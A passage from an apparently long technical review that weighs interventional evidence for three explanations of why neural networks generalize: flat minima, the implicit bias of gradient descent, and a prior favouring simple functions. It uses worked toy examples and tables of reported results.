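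Still, defenders of a measure who limit its scope need to state that scope before the test, preferably with a reason. If they drop CIFAR-10 after the measure fails there, and then drop small training sets, no result can count against it. "Path norm predicts the effect of depth on SVHN" is a fair hypothesis to test on a new set of networks, but nobody has explained why it should hold on SVHN and not on CIFAR-10.

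The worst-case standard is also too lenient. The count of bad hyperparameter values would pass it without error, because every comparison changes a hyperparameter and the count always changes with it. Dziugaite and colleagues note that robust prediction amounts to finding causes only if the test covers every possible intervention, and they don't claim to have identified any causes. Their comparisons, like those in most of these studies, omit the most important intervention, which is to change the measure itself while holding the hyperparameters fixed.

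## Testing the claim that flat minima explain generalization

The flatness claim has two causal steps. First, the small random batches in stochastic gradient descent add noise to training, which pushes the weights out of narrow valleys in the training loss until they settle in a wide one. Second, being in a wide valley causes the network to make fewer errors on new data.

*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) summarizes a reason for the second link that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave in the 1990s. At a flat minimum, one can round the weights coarsely without raising the loss much, so they take fewer bits to write down. The network is then simple in roughly the sense that compression bounds use. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added that flatness alone isn't enough for a short description, and that the minimum should be equally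 flat for each weight.

The best-known evidence for the chain comes from Nitish Keskar and colleagues, who found that training with large batches, which makes the steps less noisy, tends to end in sharp minima and produce networks that generalize worse (recounted in Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026, *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*).

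Researchers usually measure flatness with second derivatives, which describe how fast the slope of the loss changes. The Hessian is the table of these derivatives for every pair of weights. Its trace is the sum of the curvatures along each weight. Its top eigenvalue, a common measure according to *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Both are low at a flat minimum.

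The first link holds only under some conditions. In a valley with curvature *h*, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*h*. If *h* is above 2/η, each step overshoots so far that the distance grows. At a learning rate of 0.01, training can't settle where the sharpness (the top eigenvalue of the Hessian) is above 200. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), gradient descent on the full training set drives the sharpness up to this limit, while the noise from small batches typically keeps it lower. But *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a simplified model exactly and finds that noise can lead to flatter or sharper solutions, depending on how unevenly the label noise is spread across directions.

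### Batch size and a common cause

Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, repeated the batch-size comparison with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The network fitted the training data perfectly at both batch sizes.

| Batch size | Top eigenvalue | Rise in training loss after small random changes to the weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
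| 32 | 0.19 | 158% | 85.78% |
| 1,024 | 2.24 | 1,932% | 84.17% |

The flatter network did better, but Johannsen points out that a third factor could have caused both its flatness and its accuracy, such as a good match between the model's inductive bias and the structure of the data. The two networks had the same architecture and data, so this factor would have to be something that changed with the batch size, such as the simplicity of the learned function. The learning rate also rose with the batch size in these experiments.

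Changing the batch size is therefore fat-handed, and Johannsen's control doesn't show whether flatness affects generalization. A network trained on the full dataset of only 5,000 images at every step reached only 36.7% training accuracy. It also did badly on test images, but a network that hasn't learned its training data would do badly at any level of flatness.

The effect is also small. The two networks differed twelvefold in curvature but only 1.6 percentage points in accuracy, and both beat guessing by more than 74 points.

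### The rescaling argument

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues found a way to change flatness without changing anything a network does. The smallest example has two weights:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₂ · max(0, *w*₁*x*)

Suppose the only training example is *x* = 1 with the correct answer *y* = 1, and the loss is ½(*f* − *y*)². For positive *w*₁, the output at *x* = 1 is *w*₁*w*₂, so any pair of positive weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly. The second derivative of the loss is *w*₂² with respect to *w*₁ and *w*₁² with respect to *w*₂, so the trace of the Hessian is *w*₁² + *w*₂².

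At the weights (1, 1), the trace is 1 + 1 = 2. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives (10, 0.1), where the trace is 100 + 0.01 = 100.01. The top eigenvalue also rises from 2 to 100.01. But the factors of 10 cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input and have the same test error on any data.

Rescaling a trained network, like rescaling a trained support vector machine, is a much cleaner experiment than changing the batch size, because it can change sharpness without changing the function the network computes. In any layered ReLU network, we can multiply one layer's weights and biases by a positive constant and divide the next layer's weights by the same constant. Every network that generalizes well can therefore be made as sharp as we like and still generalize equally well, so a low Hessian trace or top eigenvalue is not necessary for generalization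 in these networks.

The argument doesn't show that flat networks can generalize badly. In the example, no rescaling can bring the trace below 2, because *w*₁² + *w*₂² is at least 2 whenever the product of the weights is 1. Likewise, the lowest trace that rescaling can reach might be much higher for a network that generalizes badly than for one that generalizes well.

It also applies only to finished networks. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stability limit is 20, so gradient descent could settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). Like the norm, curvature may therefore matter during training even if it doesn't matter afterwards.

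### Measures that ignore scale

Defenders of flatness replied with new measures, such as adaptive sharpness. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the rise in loss when each weight changes in proportion to its own size. Adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the loss to 0.005 if we start from (1, 1), but to 0.5 if we start from (10, 0.1). Raising the second weight by 10% instead gives a loss of 0.005 in both cases. The paper proves that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the network's function.

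Relative flatness, which Henning Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies a similar correction to a single layer by multiplying its curvature by the size of its weights. Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper minimum. In the example, the relative flatness of the second layer is *w*₂² times the second derivative, *w*₁².

| Weights | Trace | Trace with each term multiplied by the squared weight | Relative flatness of the second layer |
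|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 2 | 1 |

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, measure how unevenly the curvature is spread over different directions. This measure also doesn't change when whole layers are rescaled, and they report that it correlates strongly with generalization. Taleghani and colleagues also report strong correlations for an exact version of relative flatness in convolutional networks.

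These measures overcome Dinh's objection, but that only removes one reason to think that flatness *can't* be a cause. They also still depend on the scale of the network's outputs. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in the right answers. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its weights by a large constant moves even its adaptive sharpness toward zero without changing its predictions. They therefore also test a version that first puts the outputs on a standard scale.

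### Flat minima that fail

If flatness were sufficient for generalization, the flattest networks that fit the data would all predict well. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) tested this on a small problem in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They used two-layer ReLU networks and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

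In one of these networks, all the flattest solutions generalize once there are somewhat more training examples than numbers in each input, provided the units have no biases. A bias is a constant added to a unit's weighted inputs before its output is computed. If the units do have biases, some of the flattest solutions are wrong on every input outside the training set.

A bias can let a network memorize its training data. Suppose each input is a list of 30 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and a unit uses one training example as its weights. The unit multiplies each weight by the matching input number and adds the products. The total is 30 for that example and at most 28 for any other input. A bias of −29 turns these into 1 and at most −1, so the unit fires only for its own example. A network with one such unit per example can store all the labels, but it outputs 0 on any other input, which counts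 as an error. With 100 training examples and more than a billion possible inputs, the error is over 99.9999%.

Wen and colleagues prove that a memorizing network of this kind can be as flat as any network that fits the data. They also prove that an equally flat network with the same architecture and training data makes no errors. Error here can therefore be 0% or nearly 100% at the same flatness, so flatness has no determinate effect on it.

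They then trained networks with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that looks for flat minima, using one example per step.

| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did the trained network generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Biases and simplified batch normalization | Yes, for suitably complete training sets | Yes |
| Biases and simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

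Batch normalization rescales each unit's signals across examples, while layer normalization rescales the signals within each example. The last row is the strongest evidence against the flatness claim, because good and bad solutions were equally flat, so something other than flatness must have led training to the good one it found.

Whether flatness rules out fitting noise also depends on the loss. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, study networks that take a single number as input. Earlier work had shown that under squared loss, flat solutions can't fit noisy labels perfectly. Under logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, Qiao and Wang construct networks that fit any labels on *n* evenly spaced points, including pure noise, and are as flat as one likes. These networks are flat because their predictions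 are extremely confident. If the network's output has size γ at every training point, the top eigenvalue is at most of order (*n*²γ + 1)*e*^−γ. For 100 points and γ = 30, this expression is about 0.00000003.

Flatness can still help when combined with other conditions. Qiao and Wang prove that if training has already found a function that generalizes at least weakly, flat solutions predict nearly as well as possible between the outermost regions where the network is uncertain. Keeping the weights small also rules out the pathological solutions.

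Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, prove a result more favorable to the claim for two-layer networks without biases under squared loss. The inputs are drawn from a normal distribution, and the labels depend on only a few directions in the input. Networks whose first-layer weights point in the wrong directions fit the training data but predict badly, and rescaling can't make them as flat as the flattest solutions. With ReLU activations, these networks stay sharper by a factor of about √*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a factor of 100 for 10,000 examples. When the labels have little noise and the network can approximate the true function well, all the flattest solutions generalize.

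Vardhan and colleagues attribute the difference from Wen's memorizing networks to the inputs. Memorizing requires every training example to be a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and they argue that this rarely happens with Gaussian inputs when there are as many examples as dimensions. This can't be right, because three points in a plane are always the corners of a triangle unless they lie on a line, and the same holds for *n* random points in *n* dimensions. The absence of biases is a more plausible reason, although Vardhan and colleagues also argue briefly that their result extends to networks with biases.

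### Pushing networks toward sharp minima

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tried to change flatness during training. They started with grokking, where fitting and generalizing happen at different times. In small transformers learning modular arithmetic, relative flatness stayed high while the network memorized and fell sharply around the time the network began to generalize. Neural collapse, in which a network's internal representations of each class shrink to a single point, began earlier.

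Timing can't show whether neural collapse or relative flatness matters, so they intervened on both. When they added a penalty that discouraged neural collapse in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy hardly changed. This is a useful control because it shows that interfering with training doesn't always reduce accuracy. They then rewarded sharpness by subtracting λ times the relative flatness of the last layer from the training loss. To keep training stable, they capped the size of that layer's weights.

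| Strength of the reward (λ) | Cap on the last layer's weights | Relative flatness | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Low | About 78% |
| 0.001 | 50 | High | Slightly below 78% |
| 0.01 | 20 | High, but below 2,000 | About 75% |
| 0.01 | 50 | About 2,000 | About 60% |
| 0.01 | 100 | Almost four times as high | About 50% |

With λ = 0.01 and a cap of 50, the network still fitted almost all the training images. The accuracy of a vision transformer, an image network with the same type of architecture as language models, fell from about 43% to 38% on 100 ImageNet classes. Two small language models lost 6 and 8 points on a sentiment task. When Han and colleagues removed the reward from the CIFAR-10 network halfway through training, relative flatness fell from 2,209.94 to 1.91 and accuracy returned to about 78%.

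The recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because when the researchers removed the reward, they also raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, introduced a schedule for lowering it and added weight decay. Any of these changes could have helped the network recover.

The second row of the table is evidence against the claim that flatness is necessary for generalization. That network stayed sharp and still came close to normal accuracy, as Han and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The other rows suggest that extreme sharpness goes with worse predictions, but the reward for sharpness may have increased errors by directly encouraging uncertain predictions, rather than through sharpness itself. Their formula for sharpness multiplies the squared size of the last layer's weights by the squared size of its inputs and by the network's uncertainty.

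In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) found a further problem with the formula. It gives only an upper limit on relative flatness, and that limit can change when relative flatness doesn't. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, with a single weight for each, 1 and −1. Its predictions depend only on the difference between the weights. Adding 10 to both gives 11 and 9, which leaves the difference at 2 and the true relative flatness unchanged. But the sum of the squared weights rises from 2 to 202, so the formula gives a value 101 times higher.

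Opazo made 45 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair had identical predictions and identical relative flatness, but their values of the formula differed by a factor of 100. After a single training step with the reward, the networks in every pair made different predictions. In five pairs of CIFAR-10 networks, some predicted probabilities differed by 0.99 or more. With a corrected formula, which first subtracts the average of the class weights, the predictions within each pair stayed almost identical. The original reward therefore acts on something other than flatness, which violates Woodward's second condition.

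That flaw may not account for Han's results. In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the original formula initially gave values only 10% to 12% higher than the corrected one, and Opazo also saw large drops in accuracy in long training runs. The five networks with the reward ended up 10.61 points behind on average and gained 11.90 points after its removal, again with changes to the optimizer. But none of the five both memorized the training data and fell at least ten points behind. A network that hadn't finished memorizing may have fallen behind because it had learned less. Opazo concludes that the experiments don't settle whether true relative flatness is necessary.

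Relative flatness is also not sufficient for generalization on its own. Han and colleagues note that the theory behind it assumes that the network's internal features of the training examples are representative of new data, and that small changes in those features don't change the correct label. A flat network can still generalize poorly if its features are unrepresentative.

### Sharper networks that predict better

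Sharpness-aware minimization, introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), intervenes in the opposite direction by trying to reduce the training loss and its sharpness together. At each step, the method estimates which small change to the weights would raise the loss most, calculates the gradient at those altered weights, and uses it to update the original weights. It often improves test accuracy, which many researchers have taken as evidence for the flatness claim.

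That would be good evidence only if the method made networks flatter and the flatness caused the improvement. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that even the first condition often fails. They trained several types of image network with and without sharpness-aware minimization, weight decay and data augmentation, using the same random seeds for each comparison, and measured sharpness in three ways, including relative flatness. Networks trained with these techniques were often sharper than the plain ones but still generalized better. Their predictions also tended to be more consistent across runs and better calibrated.

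If a technique makes a network both sharper and more accurate, greater flatness on that measure can't explain the gain. Low sharpness on these measures is therefore not necessary for better generalization in these image networks. But the experiments don't show that sharpness is harmless, because each technique changes much more than sharpness. Augmentation, for example, changes the training data, and its benefits could outweigh some harm from a sharper minimum. Some of the extra sharpness may also come from lower confidence, since uncertain predictions raise the curvature of cross-entropy loss.

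The results also depended on which networks were grouped together. Among 240 networks trained on CIFAR-10, flatter ones had smaller generalization gaps if they were trained without any of the three techniques. Networks trained with both augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization showed no such pattern. Flatness may be a useful marker of generalization when networks are trained the same way, but misleading when their training differs.

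Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the function a network has to learn. When they tightened the boundary between the classes in a synthetic two-class task, the networks became sharper but still classified new points perfectly. On this account, the function is a common cause of sharpness and accuracy.

Results from larger networks give little support to a general rule that flatter minima generalize better. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet and found that the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or even negative. Across their experiments, sharpness mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, and those settings went with better generalization in some cases and worse in others. In a simple model where they knew what determined generalization, different definitions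 of sharpness gave completely different trends, and the right definition depended on the data.

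## Testing the claim that the optimizer's implicit bias explains generalization

Even if flatness doesn't explain generalization, gradient descent may reach good solutions for some other reason. The implicit-bias claim is that gradient descent reaches some interpolating solutions rather than others, and that this bias is why networks generalize. Mathematicians have proved the first part for simple models. To test the second, researchers find weights without gradient descent and check whether the networks still generalize.

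### The smallest solution

Suppose a linear model with two weights is trained on a single example, with inputs 1 and 2 and correct output 5. The model fits the example if *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2).

If the loss is ½(*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ − 5)², its gradient is the error, *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ − 5, times the input (1, 2), so every step moves the weights along (1, 2). From (0, 0), with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step leads to (0.5, 1) and the second to (0.75, 1.5). Each step halves the remaining error, so the weights approach (1, 2).

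The solution (1, 2) has the smallest norm. Any other solution differs from it by a multiple of (2, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared norm of the other solution is 5 plus the squared length of the difference. For (3, 1), that is 5 + 5 = 10.

The same argument works for any number of examples, as long as there are fewer examples than weights and training reaches a perfect fit. Each gradient descent step adds multiples of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero are always a sum of such multiples. Any two solutions that fit the training data perfectly give the same output on every training input, so the difference between them is perpendicular to all of those inputs. That difference is also perpendicular to the solution gradient descent finds, so adding it can only increase the norm. The argument holds with or without the noise from small random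 batches, because steps on those batches also add only multiples of training inputs.

The solution that gradient descent finds depends on its starting point. From (2, −1), it ends at (3, 1), because no step changes the part of the weights perpendicular to (1, 2). For a new input (1, 0), this solution predicts 3, while the smallest solution predicts 1. Which prediction is more accurate depends on the rule that produced the data.

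### What carries over to networks

Bartlett and colleagues review several cases in which gradient methods provably minimize a norm, all for models whose output is a linear function of their input. Some very wide networks behave almost like linear models throughout training, so a similar result holds for them. But *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) notes that researchers usually prove such theorems one architecture at a time, and that each offers little insight into other networks.

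Even a small change to the architecture can change the preference. In a diagonal linear network, each weight of a linear model is built from two adjustable numbers, for instance as *w* = *u*² − *v*². The network can compute exactly the same functions as the linear model. If every *u* and *v* starts at the same value, both weights start at zero, as before. For the example above, gradient descent with extremely small steps then gives these results:

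| Starting value of every *u* and *v* | Final weights | Prediction for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 0.02 |

With a large starting value, training finds the smallest-norm solution. With a tiny starting value, it gives the first input almost no weight and comes close to (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. The data, the optimizer and the available functions are the same in all three rows, so the bias of gradient descent depends on the starting value.

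Noise can matter in these networks too. According to the literature review in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026), large steps can improve stochastic gradient descent on problems where only a few inputs matter, but make gradient descent on the full dataset worse.

In other linear networks, the preference may be for low rank rather than a small norm. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) credits Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen, among others, with showing that gradient descent leads such networks toward matrices of low rank. A matrix of rank one stretches its inputs in only one direction. Suppose a network has to fill in the missing entry of a two-by-two matrix whose top row is (?, 1) and bottom row is (1, 0). Filling in 0 gives the smallest norm, about 1.4, but the matrix then stretches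 equally in two directions. Filling in 10 raises the norm to about 10.1, but one stretch is then about 100 times the other, so the matrix is much closer to rank one. A preference for low rank would therefore push the norm up without limit. Razin and Cohen used a case like this to argue that norms may be unable to explain implicit bias in deep learning.

### Drawing weights at random

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, replaced gradient descent with guess and check, drawing every weight at random between −1 and 1. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, and only 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They also found weights that fitted every training image but misclassified all 10,000 test images, showing that bad solutions existed.

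"Loss Landscapes Are All You Need" (Chiang et al., 2023) reported that guess and check, which samples random weights until some fit the training data, generalized about as well as stochastic gradient descent. The paper proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among the weight settings that fit the training data, the ones that generalize well take up more volume. If so, almost any search would find one that generalizes well.

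Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training loss, after putting the weights on a standard scale. In a talk about the work, they acknowledged that gradient descent would do much better without this matching, because most of the randomly drawn networks had higher losses. But reaching a lower loss may be how gradient descent improves generalization. In that case the loss is a mediator, and holding it fixed removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

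Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem, which is that gradient descent's test accuracy depended on the size of the starting weights. They trained 2,000 LeNets on the same 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens and kept only networks that classified all 16 correctly. With starting weights between −1 and 1, gradient descent reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights usual in practice, gradient descent reached 96.3%.

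The scale of the weights in each layer doesn't affect which class a ReLU network of this kind chooses, so it makes no difference to guess and check, but it matters a lot for gradient descent. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients then become tiny and training practically stops, often with the boundary between the classes very close to some of the images. The two methods appeared to tie because the optimizer was badly configured in this way.

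Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training data, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. This is a fairly clean intervention because the architecture, the images and the perfect training accuracy stayed the same.

Gradient descent probably does better partly because it keeps training after the network fits the data, but that isn't the whole reason. After a single pass through the data, the properly initialized networks had losses similar to those of the random networks, and at equal loss they were still more accurate.

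When Peleg and Hein made networks wider, gradient descent improved while guess and check stayed about the same. When they added layers, guess and check got worse, and gradient descent got worse or stayed the same. They attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer and the harm from depth to the architecture.

Theory supports the first conclusion better than the second. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves, for networks that fill in missing entries of a matrix, that guess and check generalizes worse as width increases but better as depth increases. Gradient descent is therefore needed in the limit of large width but not in the limit of large depth. The two results on depth may conflict only because the tasks differ, but neither supports a general rule about deep networks.

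### Larger training sets

Guess and check becomes impractical as the training set grows. With two classes, labeling images by coin toss gets all 16 images right once in 65,536 tries on average, and all 32 right once in about 4.3 billion. Random networks have different odds, but the number of tries needed still grows exponentially.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got around this by estimating how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy, without sampling the settings independently. They used networks in which each weight is 1 or −1. Their algorithm moves through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and the more often it has visited a combination, the lower the probability that it accepts a move there. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the size of these reductions shows how common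 each combination is. Sampling at random from the settings that fit the training data perfectly would almost certainly give the test accuracy most common among them. The longest run took nearly four weeks.

These are the results for their basic network, which had 75,958 weights and learned all ten classes. The last column is the test error of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent on the full training set.

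| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Difference in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

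Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. They use this to reconcile the results of Peleg and Hein with a study of larger training sets, in which the most common solutions often matched or outperformed those from gradient descent. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) reports an even larger advantage for the most common solutions in transformers that learn arithmetic and show grokking.

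The trend is less clear than the differences in points suggest. On MNIST, both methods improved, which leaves less room for a difference in points, but random sampling went from making 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent to 2.2 times as many. Gradient descent's advantage shrank both in points and in the ratio of errors only on Fashion-MNIST. The experiments also used at most 600 images and two-valued weights, so they can't show what would happen with an ordinary network and 50,000 images.

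Still, random sampling reached 75% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 10%. For this network and dataset, the bias of gradient descent isn't needed to do much better than guessing, but it has a large effect on accuracy.

*Deep lifts* gives a theoretical reason why random sampling can work. It considers a network of width *W* and depth *D* drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data. If a smaller network of width *w* and depth *d* could also explain the data, the larger network's error on new inputs is at most of order *wdWD*/*n* for *n* examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a network 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, and a smaller one 10 wide and 3 deep, *wdWD* is 300,000, while the larger network has about nine million weights. So a guarantee is possible with far fewer examples than weights, though it still requires a great many. A version of the theorem also covers training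 sets with some wrong labels.

Pakman and colleagues point out that the volume hypothesis does not fully explain generalization, because whether a solution generalizes depends on data outside the training set. If the correct labels of all unseen images were swapped, the same common solutions would generalize poorly. Pakman and colleagues attribute the effect of volume to a bias toward simple functions.

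### When a backup hides a cause

If random sampling did match gradient descent on some task, then gradient descent would not be necessary for good generalization on that task. Its bias could still contribute to generalization when it is used. Philosophers call this kind of case preemption. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break even though it wasn't necessary.

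In the linear model, weight decay can act as a backup that hides the effect of the starting point. It shrinks even the part of the weights that the training example doesn't affect, so with mild weight decay, gradient descent ends close to (1, 2) whether it starts from (0, 0) or (2, −1). An experimenter who changed only the starting point would see almost no effect and might conclude that the starting point doesn't matter. Without weight decay, the same change moves the solution from (1, 2) to (3, 1).

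As Peleg and Hein recount, Jonas Geiping and colleagues showed in 2022 that gradient descent without random batches can perform comparably to stochastic gradient descent if it has explicit regularization. So the noise from random batches isn't necessary when such a regularizer is present. But the regularizer may do what the noise would otherwise have done, so the result doesn't show that noise has no effect in ordinary training.

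Pakman and colleagues compared training on the full dataset at every step with training on small batches, using the same optimizer, Adam, and the same learning rate for both. Full-dataset training gave higher average accuracy in 16 of 18 cases. The differences were often within the variation between runs, but there is no sign that noise from small batches helped these small networks.

Other replacements for gradient descent are less informative. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes a larger image network, VGG13, trained with 11 gradient methods and 2 others. All 13 resulting networks generalized far better than a linear model, although their performance differed. Chiang and colleagues tried searches that make small random changes to the weights and keep the ones that help, and found similar generalization. But these methods also improve the weights step by step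 from a starting point, so they may share whatever bias gradient descent has.

Other experiments keep gradient descent but change the starting weights. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu and colleagues started from the weights of a network that had first memorized random labels, and the resulting networks generalized poorly. Tan and colleagues got their poorly generalizing networks in the same way. Stochastic gradient descent is therefore not sufficient for good generalization, even on data that other networks learn well with the same optimizer. In the linear model, too, gradient descent never removes the part of bad starting weights that the training data don't affect. An explanation that appeals to implicit bias has to include the starting weights.

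Preemption can only hide real causes, so it can't account for the improvement when gradient descent further trained networks that already fitted the data. Something about the additional training made the difference, but it is uncertain which of its effects mattered and whether the same is true of large networks.

### Measuring the bias directly

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure a training procedure's implicit bias. They assume that the final weights minimize the training loss plus some unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the gradient of the penalty must cancel the gradient of the loss. The loss gradient is easy to compute, so one can look for the penalty whose gradient comes closest to canceling it.

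Suppose we stop the two-weight example after two steps, at (0.75, 1.5). The error is −1.25, so the gradient of the loss is (−1.25, −2.5). A penalty of λ/2 times the squared norm has the gradient λ(0.75, 1.5), and the two gradients cancel if λ is about 1.67. Training to the end with this penalty also leads to (0.75, 1.5), so stopping early had the same effect as penalizing large weights.

Rudoler and colleagues recover this known effect of early stopping and also estimate the penalty that corresponds to dropout in deep networks. To check an estimate, they remove the training feature, retrain with the explicit penalty and compare the results. This is a real intervention, but as they note, a match doesn't necessarily mean that the original training used that penalty, only that the two procedures are equivalent on the training set.

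A second version of the method measures how far each training update departs from the gradient of the loss. Neither version would detect the bias in the simplest case. Plain gradient descent from (0, 0) follows the gradient exactly and ends where the gradient is zero, so both would estimate a penalty of zero, even though training reaches the smallest of infinitely many solutions.

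## Testing the claim that a prior for simple functions explains generalization

If random weights tend to produce simple functions, as Pakman and colleagues suggest, almost any search that fits the data will probably find a simple one. To test whether this explains generalization, researchers have changed the strength of this tendency in a network and checked whether its error changes.

### From weights to functions

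Each setting of a network's weights determines a function, and many settings give the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call this mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map. If we draw the weights at random, the network computes each function *f* with some probability *P*(*f*). These probabilities are the network's prior over functions, and they don't depend on the training data.

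A very small network shows how uneven a prior can be. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose we draw both weights independently from a normal distribution centered on zero. There are 16 ways to assign 0 or 1 to the four possible input pairs, but the network can compute only six of them.

| Function | Weights that compute it | Probability |
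|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Both negative | 1/4 |
| OR (1 if either input is 1) | Both positive | 1/4 |
| Copy the first input | First positive, second negative but smaller in size | 1/8 |
| Copy the second input | Second positive, first negative but smaller in size | 1/8 |
| First input but not the second | First positive, second negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| Second input but not the first | Second positive, first negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
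| The other ten functions | None | 0 |

"Always 0" and OR together have half of the probability. One of the ten impossible functions is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result for this kind of network. With *n* inputs, the number of input combinations that produce a 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The only function that never produces a 1 is "always 0", so it has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. With seven inputs, that is 1/128. If all 2¹²⁸ possible functions of seven inputs were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

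This proof shows where the bias comes from in one simple network. Strictly speaking, the bias is toward lopsided functions, which give nearly all inputs the same answer. Many but not all simple functions are lopsided. For example, copying one input is at least as simple as OR but half as probable.

### Probability and complexity

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a larger network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. They drew up to 10 billion settings of its weights and counted how often each function appeared. The *r*th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89*r*), though the sample could confirm this pattern only for the most common functions. If it held for all 2¹²⁸ functions, the 10¹⁹ most common, about one in every 3 × 10¹⁹, would together have half of the total probability.

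The common functions also had short descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, *K*(*f*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints its table of outputs. No algorithm can compute it in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure related to file compression that is low when a table repeats the same patterns. They adapted a bound from information theory:

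*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

The numbers *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper limit on the probability.

The bound doesn't prove that a network favors simple functions. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, the bound would still hold, with *a* = 1 and a small *b*, because no table of 128 bits needs a description much longer than 128 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument shows only what a bias should look like if there is one. The evidence for a bias comes from the sampling.

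### From a prior to a prediction

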